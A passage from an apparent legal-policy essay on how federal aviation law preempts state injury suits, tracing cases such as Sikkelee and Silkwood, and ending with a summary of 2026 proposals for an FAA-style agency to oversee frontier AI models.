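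Judge Bea agreed that the claim should go ahead but wanted a jury to apply a national standard of care. Where no FAA rule existed, experts could testify about industry practice, for example whether every other airliner's stairs had two handrails. Without such a standard, he wrote, manufacturers would have to prepare for "fifty kinds of liability". His approach would have avoided a gap like the one that *Greene*, the gyroscope case, had left. But the careless-or-reckless rule does not cover design, so federal judges would have had to create the standard. The majority found nothing in the Aviation Act authorizing this.

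### How courts draw the line around an activity

The Third Circuit soon limited its own decision in *Abdullah* in a similar way. Joseph Elassaad, who had lost his right leg above the knee, flew from Boston to Philadelphia in February 2004 on a small Dornier jet whose stairs also had a rail on only one side. After the other passengers had left, the flight attendant returned his crutches. He started down the stairs, fell off the open side and tore cartilage in his shoulder. He had not asked for help because he thought the airline could only offer to carry him, which he considered demeaning. He said he would have accepted a wheelchair or a lift.

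The result depended on whether federal or state law set the standard of care. Rules under the Air Carrier Access Act, a 1986 law against disability discrimination by airlines, required the airline to provide help on request but not to offer it. The trial judge applied those rules and found for the airline. Under Pennsylvania negligence law, a jury might decide that the attendant should have offered help.

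In *Elassaad v. Independence Air, Inc.* (2010), the Third Circuit revived a passenger's state-law claim over a fall. It found that the FAA's safety rules covered matters such as aircraft parts, crew qualifications, seatbelts, speed and altitude, but not the crew's conduct while passengers were getting on or off. The rule against careless or reckless operation did not apply either. The FAA had explained in 1967 that the rule's paragraph on ground operations was limited to acts that move the aircraft or work its controls, such as starting an engine. When Elassaad fell, the plane had already parked and the crew had opened the door and lowered the stairs. The court left open whether taxiing or opening the door would count as operating the aircraft.

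The court in *Elassaad* also held that the disability rules were meant to prevent discrimination, not to set a standard of care for negligence, though a jury could consider them. This is the strongest argument for the limited-field view. The lack of a federal standard left injured people with no claim in the blood-clot and gyroscope cases, but in *Elassaad* it was a reason to keep the state's standard.

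The Ninth Circuit treated the disability rules differently in *Gilstrap v. United Air Lines* (2013). Michelle Gilstrap, who had difficulty walking, sued United under California law for failing to give her enough help moving through the airport. The court held that the federal access rules determined when an airline had to assist her, but that state law could still provide the remedy. On that reasoning, a passenger in California who never asked for help would probably lose a claim like Elassaad's.

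Three years later, the same court found a much narrower preempted field. The National Federation of the Blind had sued United under state law over ticketing kiosks. After the appeal was argued, the Department of Transportation issued a rule on making kiosks accessible. *Nat'l Fed. of the Blind v. United Airlines* (2016) held that this one rule was pervasive enough to occupy the field of kiosk accessibility. The court treated the department's access rules on other subjects as irrelevant. An agency can therefore displace state law on a narrow subject by writing one detailed rule, even while a lawsuit is under way.

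The main practical objection is that no one can be sure in advance how a court will define the activity. Stairs could belong to "aircraft design", "boarding" or "emergency exits". According to vLex's *Keeping An Eye On 'Pervasive Regulation' In Aviation*, courts examine the regulations separately for each theory of liability. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit's Nuanced Approach to FAA Preemption Leads to Greater Uncertainty* argues that this invites lawyers to describe the same accident in whatever way best avoids federal law. Elassaad's complaint blamed the design of the steps, their maintenance and the crew's failure to help him. It can also be unclear which rules count. In the 2025 deplaning suit, JetBlue relied on federal rules about where flight attendants must be while passengers leave, although the Third Circuit had found no rules on the crew's conduct at that stage.

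The limited-field view also faces a more basic difficulty. It gives great weight to existing rules, but the Supreme Court struck down the curfew in *Burbank* before much of the federal noise regulation existed. Defenders of the view can answer that Congress had specifically ordered federal agencies to deal with aircraft noise, while the Aviation Act contains no comparable instruction about handrails or helping passengers down the stairs. That is a good answer for *Martin*'s stairs and Elassaad's fall, but a weaker one for engine design, because the Act expressly requires the FAA to set standards for it.

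### A helicopter at a power line

New York courts now disagree about how to separate flying from ordinary work. In each of two accidents, a helicopter hit power lines that workers were repairing from a platform attached to the aircraft. A lineman working outside the helicopter brought the first lawsuit, *Scaletta v. Michels Power*. A state appeals court let him sue a power company under New York's workplace-safety laws because the same standards protected all construction workers at height and the company had not operated the helicopter.

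The second lawsuit came from Scott Fabia, the co-pilot in an October 2018 crash, who jumped from about 75 feet. In *Fabia v. Power Authority of the State of New York* (2026), a different department of the New York Appellate Division held that federal law preempted his state claims. Fabia called the helicopter itself an inadequate "safety device," so his claims could not be separated from how the crew flew it. The court dismissed the claims that would have made the defendants liable without fault but let the negligence claims continue under the careless-or-reckless rule.

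The difference between a lineman and a pilot could explain both results, but the Appellate Division in *Fabia* also criticized *Scaletta* directly. The judges thought the earlier court should have asked whether state claims would interfere with federal *regulation* of air safety, rather than whether the lineman's claims would interfere with air safety itself. A contractor liable for conditions aboard a helicopter would have a reason to start directing the flight, although FAA rules make the pilot the final authority. This is a persuasive argument for federal control of a flight in progress. The judges were less convincing when they called the federal rule a "recklessness standard" looser than negligence, since the rule also prohibits careless flying.

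### The engine in the rented Cessna

The most important design case began in July 2005, when David Sikkelee crashed a rented Cessna 172 shortly after taking off from Brevard, North Carolina. He died, and his brother, a passenger, was badly hurt. His widow, Jill, blamed the carburetor, which mixes fuel with air. Four bolts with lock-tab washers held its two halves together, and she argued that the engine's vibration had loosened them and let fuel leak. Lycoming built the engine in 1969 under a type certificate the FAA issued in 1966.

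A type certificate approves a design in detail, including its dimensions, materials and operating limits. For a wide-body airliner, a manufacturer might submit 300,000 drawings and 2,000 engineering reports and fly 1,600 hours of tests. The manufacturer must then build what the FAA approved. A developer whose AI model had passed a mandatory federal review would be in much the same position if someone sued over a flaw in the model. The turbulence case and the Mesa descent are less similar, because those suits were about how a crew had used an approved aircraft.

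Sikkelee's widow sued in 2007 under Pennsylvania law. The trial judge held that *Abdullah* required a federal standard of care, so the widow rewrote her complaint to allege breaches of FAA engine rules. Shortly before trial, the judge concluded that those rules could not be turned into usable jury instructions. He decided that the type certificate itself must be the standard, so Lycoming had met it by obtaining the FAA's approval. He was uneasy with the result and wrote that he imagined his holdings "have little to do with Congressional intent".

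The Third Circuit held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016) that design and manufacturing claims fall outside the field described in *Abdullah*. State standards of care apply to these claims unless a particular claim conflicts with federal law. Manufacturers had hoped for the opposite ruling, according to Jones Day's *Deciphering Sikkelee* (2016).

The Third Circuit began with the presumption against preemption. The Tenth Circuit had refused to apply it to air safety in *O'Donnell* because federal interests had long dominated the subject. The Third Circuit answered that federal control of flying had coexisted with state control of lawsuits. A month before Congress passed the 1958 Act, the court had decided a suit over a plane that broke apart in midair by asking whether the manufacturer had been negligent under the common law, and it had treated the design's federal certificate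 as only one piece of evidence. The 1958 Act copied the certification provisions from the 1938 Act almost word for word. If a certificate did not bar design suits under the old law, it is hard to see why the same words would bar them under the new one.

### What "minimum standards" means for a design

*Sikkelee* concluded that, for manufacturing, the Aviation Act's phrase "minimum standards" "means what it says", so a certificate is a baseline that state law may exceed. But the Act also uses "minimum" for operating rules, and *Abdullah* had found that the word did not prevent federal law from occupying that field. So the word alone cannot explain why pilots and manufacturers should be treated differently.

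This is because FAA operating rules govern what crews do in flight, while the agency's design rules set out what applicants must show to get a certificate. Many of the design rules are narrow technical specifications, such as the requirement that an electric ignition system have at least two igniters. The rule for Lycoming's fuel system required little more than that it supply "an appropriate mixture of fuel" in all flight conditions. A jury could not easily decide from that rule whether lock-tab washers were a reasonable way to hold a carburetor together.

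The FAA also has no design equivalent of the careless-or-reckless rule, which filled such gaps in *Abdullah*. The FAA told the court in *Sikkelee* that a federal standard of care should apply to design claims too, but it could not identify one, so the judges gave this part of its submission little weight.

This is a strong argument against a federal standard that no one can state, but a weaker one about what Congress intended, because it depends on how the FAA happened to write its rules. If the agency adopted a rule against careless design, the contrast with its operating rules would largely disappear. The argument would also depend on how an AI agency wrote its rules. Rules that only listed the tests a model must pass would look like the FAA's design rules, while a general duty on developers to prevent harm would look more like the rule for pilots.

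The Third Circuit overstated the case when it added that no federal appeals court had ever held that federal law occupied the field for an aviation product claim, because *Greene* had rejected a failure-to-warn claim against a manufacturer. But the appeals courts had consistently let design-defect claims go ahead under state law, though for different reasons.

### What the 1994 Act implies

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 set the 18-year limit on suits against small-aircraft manufacturers. The limit runs from delivery, or from the installation of a new part, and covers planes with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not on scheduled passenger flights. Like Robb, the judges in *Sikkelee* thought the limit would be pointless unless state design suits were otherwise allowed.

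Lycoming replied that the 1994 Act's time limit could still protect manufacturers in suits based on violations of federal rules, such as a failure to tell the FAA about a defect. The court answered that the Act already denies this protection to manufacturers that mislead the FAA or withhold required information from it. The court's answer goes slightly too far, because that exception covers only dealings with the FAA. The limit could still protect a manufacturer that carelessly built a part to the wrong dimensions. On Lycoming's reading, the Act would therefore still have some effect, but very little for a statute meant to reduce the "long tail of liability" from old aircraft.

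The House committee's report was more explicit, describing the 1994 Act as a very limited preemption of state law and saying that before the 18 years are up, state law "will continue to govern fully". Lycoming objected that Congress's views in 1994 were a poor guide to what it had meant in 1958. The court relied on *Silkwood*, in which the Supreme Court had used a later statute and its committee report to decide how far the Atomic Energy Act displaced state suits. This evidence is less direct for airliners, which the 1994 Act mostly does not cover, but they get their type certificates under the same section of the Aviation Act.

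### When an approval blocks a state claim

Type certificates still matter under *Sikkelee*. A manufacturer may not depart from the approved design without permission, so a state duty to use a different design might require it to break federal law. The FAA suggested that a claim would fail if it challenged an aspect of the design that the agency had expressly approved, but could go ahead if the agency had left that aspect to the manufacturer. The Third Circuit found this distinction helpful but did not define the exact boundary. It sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for Lycoming again, this time because the company could not have changed the carburetor on its own.

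FAA rules classify design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the product's airworthiness, and a manufacturer can get it approved by any method the FAA accepts. For example, an engineer authorized to act for the FAA can approve it, and that engineer may be the manufacturer's own employee. All other changes are major and need an amended or supplemental certificate.

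The second appeal depended on how this system compared with federal drug regulation. The maker of a brand-name drug can strengthen its warning label before the regulator approves the change. The Supreme Court therefore allowed a state claim over a label in *Wyeth v. Levine*, where there was no "clear evidence" that the regulator would have rejected a stronger warning. Generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name drug and its label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* and *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the Court held that they could not be liable under state law for failing to make changes that federal law prohibited.

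In the Third Circuit's *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2018), two of the three judges compared the engine maker Lycoming to a brand-name drug manufacturer because it controlled its own design and had changed the engine's certificate many times. The FAA had originally required safety wire to keep the carburetor's bolts tight, but dropped the requirement at Lycoming's request. In 1971 the FAA sent the company a list of 16 incidents of loose screws. By the next year it had forwarded 45 reports and asked what Lycoming proposed to do. In 1973 Lycoming told mechanics to check the screws and retighten them, but did not change the design. The majority thought the FAA would probably have approved a return to safety wire, so it held that federal law did not block the claim.

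Judge Roth dissented on this point. In her reading, the test in the drug cases was whether a company could make the change without prior approval. Lycoming could not, since both major and minor changes needed some form of FAA approval. The majority admitted that the FAA had no procedure like the one that let Wyeth change its label before getting approval. Roth also noted that at oral argument the widow's lawyers had treated safety wire as a minor change, which by definition has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, even as they argued that it would have prevented the crash.

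Roth's reading fits the drug cases better. It also fits the 2016 opinion, in which the court warned that the mere possibility of FAA approval does not make it possible to obey both federal and state law. But her rule would restore much of the protection manufacturers lost in 2016, because nearly every design claim depends on a change that needs approval. The majority objected that a company could then know its product was dangerous, do nothing and escape liability.

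Jones Day's *Sikkelee Round Two* (2018) points out that the decision did not address obstacle preemption. A manufacturer could therefore still argue that a verdict would frustrate a federal purpose, even if the FAA would have let it change the design.

An AI agency's rules on updating released models could matter as much as its original approval of them. Developers who could fix a model first and notify the agency later would be in Wyeth's position, and state claims against them would often survive. If every change needed advance approval, developers could make Roth's argument for preemption.

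Sikkelee's widow argued that Lycoming was negligent because it broke an FAA rule requiring manufacturers to report defects. All three Third Circuit judges agreed that this claim failed, and the court held that she could not use the federal reporting duty as the standard of care in a state suit over a defective design. Likewise, an AI developer might have to report a dangerous flaw to an agency, but an injured person might not be able to sue over a missing report. That person would have to show that the model itself was defective under state law.

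### The Army helicopter

The Second Circuit could have decided whether design claims fall within the federal field, but it resolved the case before it on a narrower ground. The case arose from an Army helicopter crash that killed Captain John David Hortman and Chief Warrant Officer Steven Redd during a training exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, on August 8, 2011. About 36 seconds before the crash, the module that controlled the engine's fuel detected an anomaly and fixed the flow at its current rate. The pilots had to switch to manual control and could not recover in time.

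Their families sued Rolls-Royce and Goodrich, which had worked together on the module. They blamed a faulty component and a maintenance manual that did not tell mechanics to check it. Two weeks earlier, the helicopter had trouble with its fuel module, and Army engineers followed the manual and put it back into service. The trial judge dismissed the suit. Like the judge in *Sikkelee*, he gave great weight to the type certificate, which he thought showed that the engine met federal standards.

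The Second Circuit revived the suit in *Jones v. Goodrich Pump & Engine Control Systems, Inc.* (2023) because the Aviation Act gives the FAA power over the safety of "civil aircraft", a term that excludes aircraft the armed forces own or operate. The manufacturers replied that the Army's contract had required FAA certification, but the court held that a contract could not enlarge the field Congress meant to occupy. It noted that some federal statutes let contract terms displace state law, but the Aviation Act does not. An AI developer that accepted federal certification as a condition of a government contract would have the same difficulty claiming preemption.

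Public Citizen, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, had argued more broadly that product claims are outside the federal field. It reports that the court agreed, but the court relied on the difference between civil and military aircraft. Kreindler's *Aviation Federal Preemption and Products Liability Standards* notes that the Second Circuit has still not squarely decided the question for civil designs. This matters in New York, where the Appellate Division said in *Fabia* that the federal field includes aircraft design as well as operation. No federal appeals court has gone that far with a claim of defective design.

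### The manufacturers' reply

Manufacturers object that the limited-field view lets juries in each state second-guess approved designs. Judge Bea explained in *Martin* why this could be harder on manufacturers than on airlines. An airline knows where it flies and can expect local ideas about safety to apply, but a manufacturer sells the same design throughout the country and abroad without knowing where each plane will end up. If a Pennsylvania jury rejects lock-tab washers and a Texas jury accepts them, the company cannot sensibly fit different fasteners for each state. The strictest juries could therefore set the design for everyone, although each has seen only one accident and the FAA has reviewed the whole engine.

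The judges in the first *Sikkelee* appeal replied that other manufacturers that sell in all fifty states face the same risk, and that aircraft manufacturers had always faced it. They also thought state suits made flying safer by giving companies a reason to fix their designs after certification. The FAA acknowledged "some tension" between these suits and national uniformity, but said Congress had balanced uniformity against compensation for victims.

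Sikkelee's widow also attacked the quality of FAA review, arguing that the agency's approvals should have no preemptive effect because it delegates about 90% of its certification work to private people and organizations. The Third Circuit rejected this argument because the FAA still makes the final decision and federal law still binds the manufacturer to the approved design. An AI agency that relied on developers' own tests could expect courts to reject the same argument against its approvals.

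The objection is strongest when a jury condemns a feature that FAA engineers chose after comparing it with the alternatives, which is close to the situation in which the FAA says its approval should block the claim. It is much weaker when the agency never considered the feature, as with the second handrail, or later came to doubt it. A jury that faulted Lycoming's washers would hardly be overruling the FAA, which had been asking the company since 1972 how it planned to fix the problem.

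## What Supreme Court decisions say about the points in dispute

Judges who disagree about preemption in air safety are mostly divided on three questions: whether a damages verdict is a form of state regulation, whether a statute that preserves other remedies also preserves the duties those remedies enforce, and how much evidence a court needs before it infers preemption that Congress did not state. The Supreme Court has never answered any of these questions in a suit over an air accident. It has addressed all three across cases about plutonium, trucks, boats and a bombing at a military base, and its answers do not all favor the same side.

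### Whether a damages verdict is regulation

Kerr-McGee, a company that made plutonium fuel in Oklahoma, argued that a jury verdict is a form of regulation, so a state that may not write safety rules for an industry should not be able to impose them through a jury. It made this argument against the estate of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at its plant. Monitors found plutonium on her on three successive days in November 1974. A company team then found it in her apartment, and many of her belongings had to be disposed of. She died days later in an unrelated car accident, and her father sued under Oklahoma law. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Federal regulators had investigated the incident and found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

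In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), five Supreme Court justices reversed a Tenth Circuit ruling that had struck out punitive damages against Kerr-McGee for its handling of radiation. The Tenth Circuit had reasoned that the damages intruded on federal control as much as a state statute would. Kerr-McGee argued that Oklahoma could not punish it because the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety.

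Justice White, writing for the majority, accepted that a verdict is "regulatory in the sense that" a plant faces liability if it falls short of state standards. He also admitted that there was "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and state liability, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Congress had given people injured by radiation no federal remedy, and when it passed a law on insurance for nuclear accidents in 1957, the responsible committee wrote that state law established the rights of anyone injured. White therefore asked only whether the award conflicted with federal law. He found that it did not, because a company could pay both a federal fine and state damages. Justice Blackmun objected that Congress had excluded the states because they lacked technical expertise, yet the majority was letting a jury penalize a company for ignoring whatever precautions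 the jury thought adequate.

*Silkwood* supports Judge Eid more than the *Bradshaw* majority allowed. The jurors had applied Oklahoma's own rules on negligence and strict liability (liability without fault), so the state's standard of care survived along with its remedy in a field that federal law occupied. The evidence of what Congress intended also resembles the evidence in aviation, where there is no federal damages claim for negligence and the statute requires airlines to carry liability insurance. The Aviation Act also has a savings clause, which Justice White's argument in *Silkwood* did not need.

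Supporters of the broad-field view can reply in two ways. First, White limited his test to "damages for radiation injuries", and he had committee reports written within a few years of the 1954 nuclear statute, whereas the closest equivalent in aviation, the House report on the 18-year limit, came 36 years after the Aviation Act. Second, federal rules required Kerr-McGee to keep releases as low as reasonably achievable, and the trial judge had held that a company could not prove compliance just by staying under a fixed limit. A gross lapse might therefore have broken the federal standard too, much as careless flying breaks the FAA's general rule, but the majority did not uphold the award on that ground.

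In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Court reached the opposite result in another field occupied by federal law, holding that federal control of locomotive equipment displaced state claims over asbestos in locomotive parts. It reasoned that common-law duties regulate equipment just as statutes do. *Kurns* built on the 1926 firebox decision that Judge Crary had cited against Burbank. The best explanation for the difference is that White had specific evidence that Congress expected state suits to continue.

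In the most recent case, a truck in Illinois veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's stopped tractor-trailer, and he lost a leg. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment, for choosing a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The relevant statute was the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994, although the provisions at issue concern trucking. They bar state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers, but preserve "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". Montgomery's negligence claim fell within that exception only if it was an exercise of regulatory authority.

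In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a state regulates safety partly through the duties its courts impose in negligence cases. Justice Barrett cited *Kurns* and treated the point as common ground. The federal government had conceded it, though it argued for preemption on other grounds and lost. Because no one disputed the point, the justices did not have to consider arguments against it. They also assumed, without deciding, that the statute would have preempted the claim if the exception had not applied.

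Supporters of each view of aviation preemption can cite the decision. On the broad-field view, if a standard of care is regulation, then Oklahoma's "utmost care" rule is as much a safety rule as New Mexico's training requirement for people who serve alcohol on planes, and it should also be preempted. The difference in wording also supports this view, because Congress preserved "regulatory authority" for trucks but only "remedies" for aircraft, and "remedies" is an odd word for a duty that regulates conduct.

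A defender of the savings-clause view would point out that Montgomery kept his whole claim, including the state's standard of care. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, added in a concurring opinion that Congress had deregulated the economics of trucking while leaving the existing safety system largely intact, "including state tort suits". The Airline Deregulation Act uses the same words about prices, routes and services, so the same could be said of it. This restores only a little of the inference that *Cleveland* drew from that statute, because it suggests that Congress took no authority over safety from the states in 1978 but leaves open how much it had taken in 1958.

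Kavanaugh's concurrence helps the limited-field view most. He noted that federal regulators require brokers to choose a registered trucking company but set no safety standards for that choice. He doubted that Congress would let brokers operate in a "black hole" without meaningful safety regulation. Judge Cole had made much the same objection in the gyroscope case. But Kavanaugh spoke for only two justices, and he was interpreting an express exception.

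After *Montgomery*, it is hard to argue that a verdict is not a form of regulation. That favors the broad-field view on this point, but it does not defeat the claim of a passenger who can show, as Silkwood's father did, that Congress accepted this kind of regulation.

### Whether a savings clause preserves state duties

In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat, and the propeller of its outboard motor killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer, Mercury Marine, because the motor had no propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 allows the Coast Guard to set "minimum safety standards" for recreational boats, and bars states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat equipment that differs from the federal rules. It also has a savings clause, under which complying with federal standards "does not relieve a person from liability at common law". The Coast Guard had considered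 requiring propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the damages claim proceed in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002; opinion on FindLaw). Justice Stevens read "a law or regulation" to mean enacted rules, because the savings clause implies that there are common-law claims to save. He thought it "perfectly rational" for Congress to displace state regulations but keep damages suits, since suits also compensate victims. He also accepted that Congress might have occupied the field for state statutes and regulations alone. Judge Eid proposed nearly the same arrangement for aviation.

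This does not show that Eid was right about the Aviation Act, because the boat statute, like the vehicle-safety statute in *Myrick*, preserves liability in clearer words. The federal schemes also differ. Stevens distinguished *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), in which the Court had rejected Washington State's design rules for oil tankers that federal officials had already certified as safe, by observing that the Coast Guard did not have to regulate every aspect of boat safety or certify every recreational boat. The FAA issues certificates, which makes it more like the tanker regulator. But Stevens also noted that *Ray* had not purported to preempt common-law claims, so it helps manufacturers less against an injured passenger's lawsuit than against state legislation.

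The manufacturer's last argument was uniformity, one of the boat statute's main goals. Stevens replied that this interest was "not unyielding" and could not displace compensation for victims unless the Coast Guard decided otherwise. The Coast Guard had never said that damages suits interfered with its work. The FAA has said for decades that they do interfere with its own, so an airline would have a stronger argument on this point than Mercury Marine did.

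*Sprietsma* also bears on the gaps in FAA rules. Mercury Marine argued that the Coast Guard's refusal to require propeller guards amounted to a policy against them. The Coast Guard's advisers had studied the question for 18 months and found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, and that fitting them to all existing boats would cost too much. The Court held that the Coast Guard had found only that the evidence did not justify a federal requirement, so a jury could still decide that a particular kind of boat needed a particular kind of guard. A federal decision not to regulate something can displace state law only if the agency meant that no one should regulate it.

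The same test would help the passengers with blood clots. The FAA had no rule requiring a warning about clots, but it had not decided that airlines should be free of any duty to warn. The Fifth Circuit's best answer is that the FAA advised airlines to put only essential information on safety cards, which is closer to a policy than anything the Coast Guard had issued. However, Stevens had separately rejected the argument that the boat statute occupied the field. If federal law does occupy the field of air safety, a state duty to warn fails even without a specific FAA policy against clot warnings.

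### How readily the Court now infers preemption

In recent years the Court has become less willing to find preemption that Congress did not write down. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, although a mining company argued that the state's real concern was radiation hazards that federal law controls. Justice Gorsuch, in an opinion only two other justices joined, wrote that a "brooding federal interest" is never enough and that a party must identify federal text that displaces the state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), five justices allowed Kansas to prosecute unauthorized immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. They held that the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not preempt state law.

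A larger majority of the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a similar principle in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. Hencely sued Fluor under state law for negligently supervising the man. The lower courts held that the federal interest in combat operations barred the suit, but Justice Thomas and five other justices disagreed. According to the official summary on FindLaw, which cites *Garcia*, only rights or restrictions that come from the Constitution or a valid federal statute or treaty can preempt state law.

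Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) reads *Hencely* as a sign that the Court wants a clear basis in a statute for preemption. The justices did not split along the usual ideological lines. Thomas, a long-standing skeptic of preemption according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), wrote for a majority that included all three liberal justices. Alito, Kavanaugh and Chief Justice Roberts dissented. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that Alito thought state juries should not judge security on a base in an active war zone.

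Two months later, most of the *Hencely* majority voted for preemption in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case. According to Dechert, Kavanaugh's seven-justice majority included Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett. These justices evidently accept preemption, even of a jury's verdict, when Congress has written an express preemption clause.

The Aviation Act has no such clause for safety. None of these decisions abolished field preemption, and defenders of the broad-field view can say that they infer the field from a statute, which Fluor could not do. But some of their usual evidence would persuade fewer justices now. *Burbank* relied partly on remarks that two members of Congress made before a vote, and *Montalvo* relied partly on the general advantages of uniform rules. Lower courts must still follow *Burbank*, but the justices could decline to extend it from noise curfews to crash suits, and the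 recent decisions make that more likely.

### The petitions in *Sikkelee*

Lycoming, which built the engine in David Sikkelee's rented Cessna, twice asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Aviation Act displaces state design claims. The FAA had already sided with the manufacturer in a September 2015 letter brief, filed at the Third Circuit's invitation, which Morgan Lewis' *FAA Weighs In on Preemption in Product Liability Litigation* describes as taking a broad approach to preemption. The agency repeated the government's position from *Cleveland* that injured people could sue under state law, but courts had to judge the design by federal standards. The Third Circuit rejected that argument in 2016, and on November 28 the Supreme Court refused to hear Lycoming's appeal, according to Katten's *Supreme Court declines to clarify whether federal laws pre-empt aviation product liability* (2017).

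After Lycoming lost again in the Third Circuit in 2018, Avco Corporation, which had acquired Lycoming, raised the whole question again in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019). Airbus's American subsidiary and aerospace trade groups filed briefs. According to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Avco Corp. v. Sikkelee*, the justices asked in June 2019 for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court.

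The reply, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2019), sets out the government's case in full. It argued that Congress had reserved aircraft design for federal law. It also argued that state standards would conflict with the FAA's work, because manufacturers would have to divert time from certification to meet differing state requirements. In its view, the statute's reference to "minimum standards" did not rule out preemption, because the Court had displaced Washington's tanker rules in *Ray* under a statute with similar wording.

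The government read the savings clause much as the *Bradshaw* majority later did. On this reading, a victim could sue under state law if a manufacturer had broken a federal obligation, for instance by building an engine that did not match its type certificate or hiding a known problem from the FAA. That would allow more lawsuits than manufacturers sometimes want. The reading would not have helped Sikkelee's widow with her main claim, because the FAA had approved the washers she blamed.

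The brief cites neither *Silkwood* nor *Sprietsma*, the two decisions hardest to reconcile with its argument. It relies heavily on *Ray*, which concerned a state's own regulations and involved no injured person. The government would presumably answer with *Kurns*, which barred a damages suit, but the brief cites that case only for the general test of field preemption.

The government thought the Third Circuit was wrong but advised the justices not to take the case. No other federal appeals court had ruled that a type certificate bars all design suits. Lycoming might still prove on remand that a particular state duty conflicted with FAA rules, and the government wanted a fuller factual record first. It also thought the FAA should have time to consider changing its system after the Boeing 737 Max crashes. It took no position on aviation suits that did not involve products, including what standard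 should apply to a crew.

The Court refused the petition on January 13, 2020 (Kreindler). The *Sikkelee* parties settled in March 2021, six days before trial (Mahoney 2022), so the fuller record never led to a ruling. No later petition appears to have brought the issue back. *Airplane!* (Birmingham 2025) still treated the status of design claims as unsettled.

### What could settle the disagreement

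A Supreme Court decision in a case about flying, such as *Bradshaw*, would settle more than a decision in another design case, because the justices would have to decide whether federal law occupies the field of flight operations and whether "remedies" includes the standard of care. In a design case they could avoid both questions by holding, as the Third Circuit did, that design is outside the field. Getting a case before the Court is difficult, though, because the federal appeals courts mostly apply federal standards to crews and state standards to designs. A losing party therefore often cannot point to a direct conflict between courts, which the government found missing in *Sikkelee*.

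Congress could settle the dispute with one sentence of legislation. If it copied the boat statute's savings clause into aviation law, juries could apply state standards to companies that had obeyed every FAA rule. If it instead adapted the pesticide clause from *Monsanto* to aircraft safety, the new clause would probably displace jury verdicts along with state regulations. Congress has not changed the meaning of the aviation savings clause since 1958.

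The FAA could also act, but a rule that merely announced that the Aviation Act preempts state standards would probably carry little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court gave no weight to a similar announcement by the Food and Drug Administration, which had reversed its earlier position without first asking for public comment. The FAA could avoid both problems, because its position has been consistent and it could invite comments. But *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges might still learn from the FAA how state suits affect its work, as they did from the Transportation Department in *Geier*, but they would decide for themselves what Congress meant in 1958.

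A rule imposing real duties would have more effect. If the FAA required a particular fastener, a state could not demand another. If it forbade careless design in general, it would supply the federal standard that the Third Circuit could not find. Even such a rule's power to preempt state law is slightly less secure than it was. Bracewell (2026) notes that Justice Thomas's *Monsanto* concurrence raised the question of whether federal agency action can preempt state law at all. If a majority decided that it cannot, the FAA's rules would lose much of their force against state law, and Congress would have to preempt state law itself.

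## Proposals for an FAA-style agency for frontier AI

By December 2026 the United States still had no AI agency with powers like the FAA's. AI companies and members of Congress had proposed several kinds of federal oversight, which differed most on whether the government could stop a model's release. The Trump administration had also begun to control some releases without waiting for a statute. The details of the proposals matter because courts look largely at what Congress told an agency to do when they decide how much state law a federal scheme displaces.

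### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did much to make the comparison with the FAA prominent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that frontier models resemble cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wrote that models should therefore have to go through technical testing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards.

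Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei had feared that stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 would miss the real dangers, because no one yet knew what form those dangers would take. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity.

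Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would focus on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would ordinarily fall outside all four.

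Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model it released, and an assessment of its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk assessment, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

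Anthropic offers Congress options for enforcing these duties. Under one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports and evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

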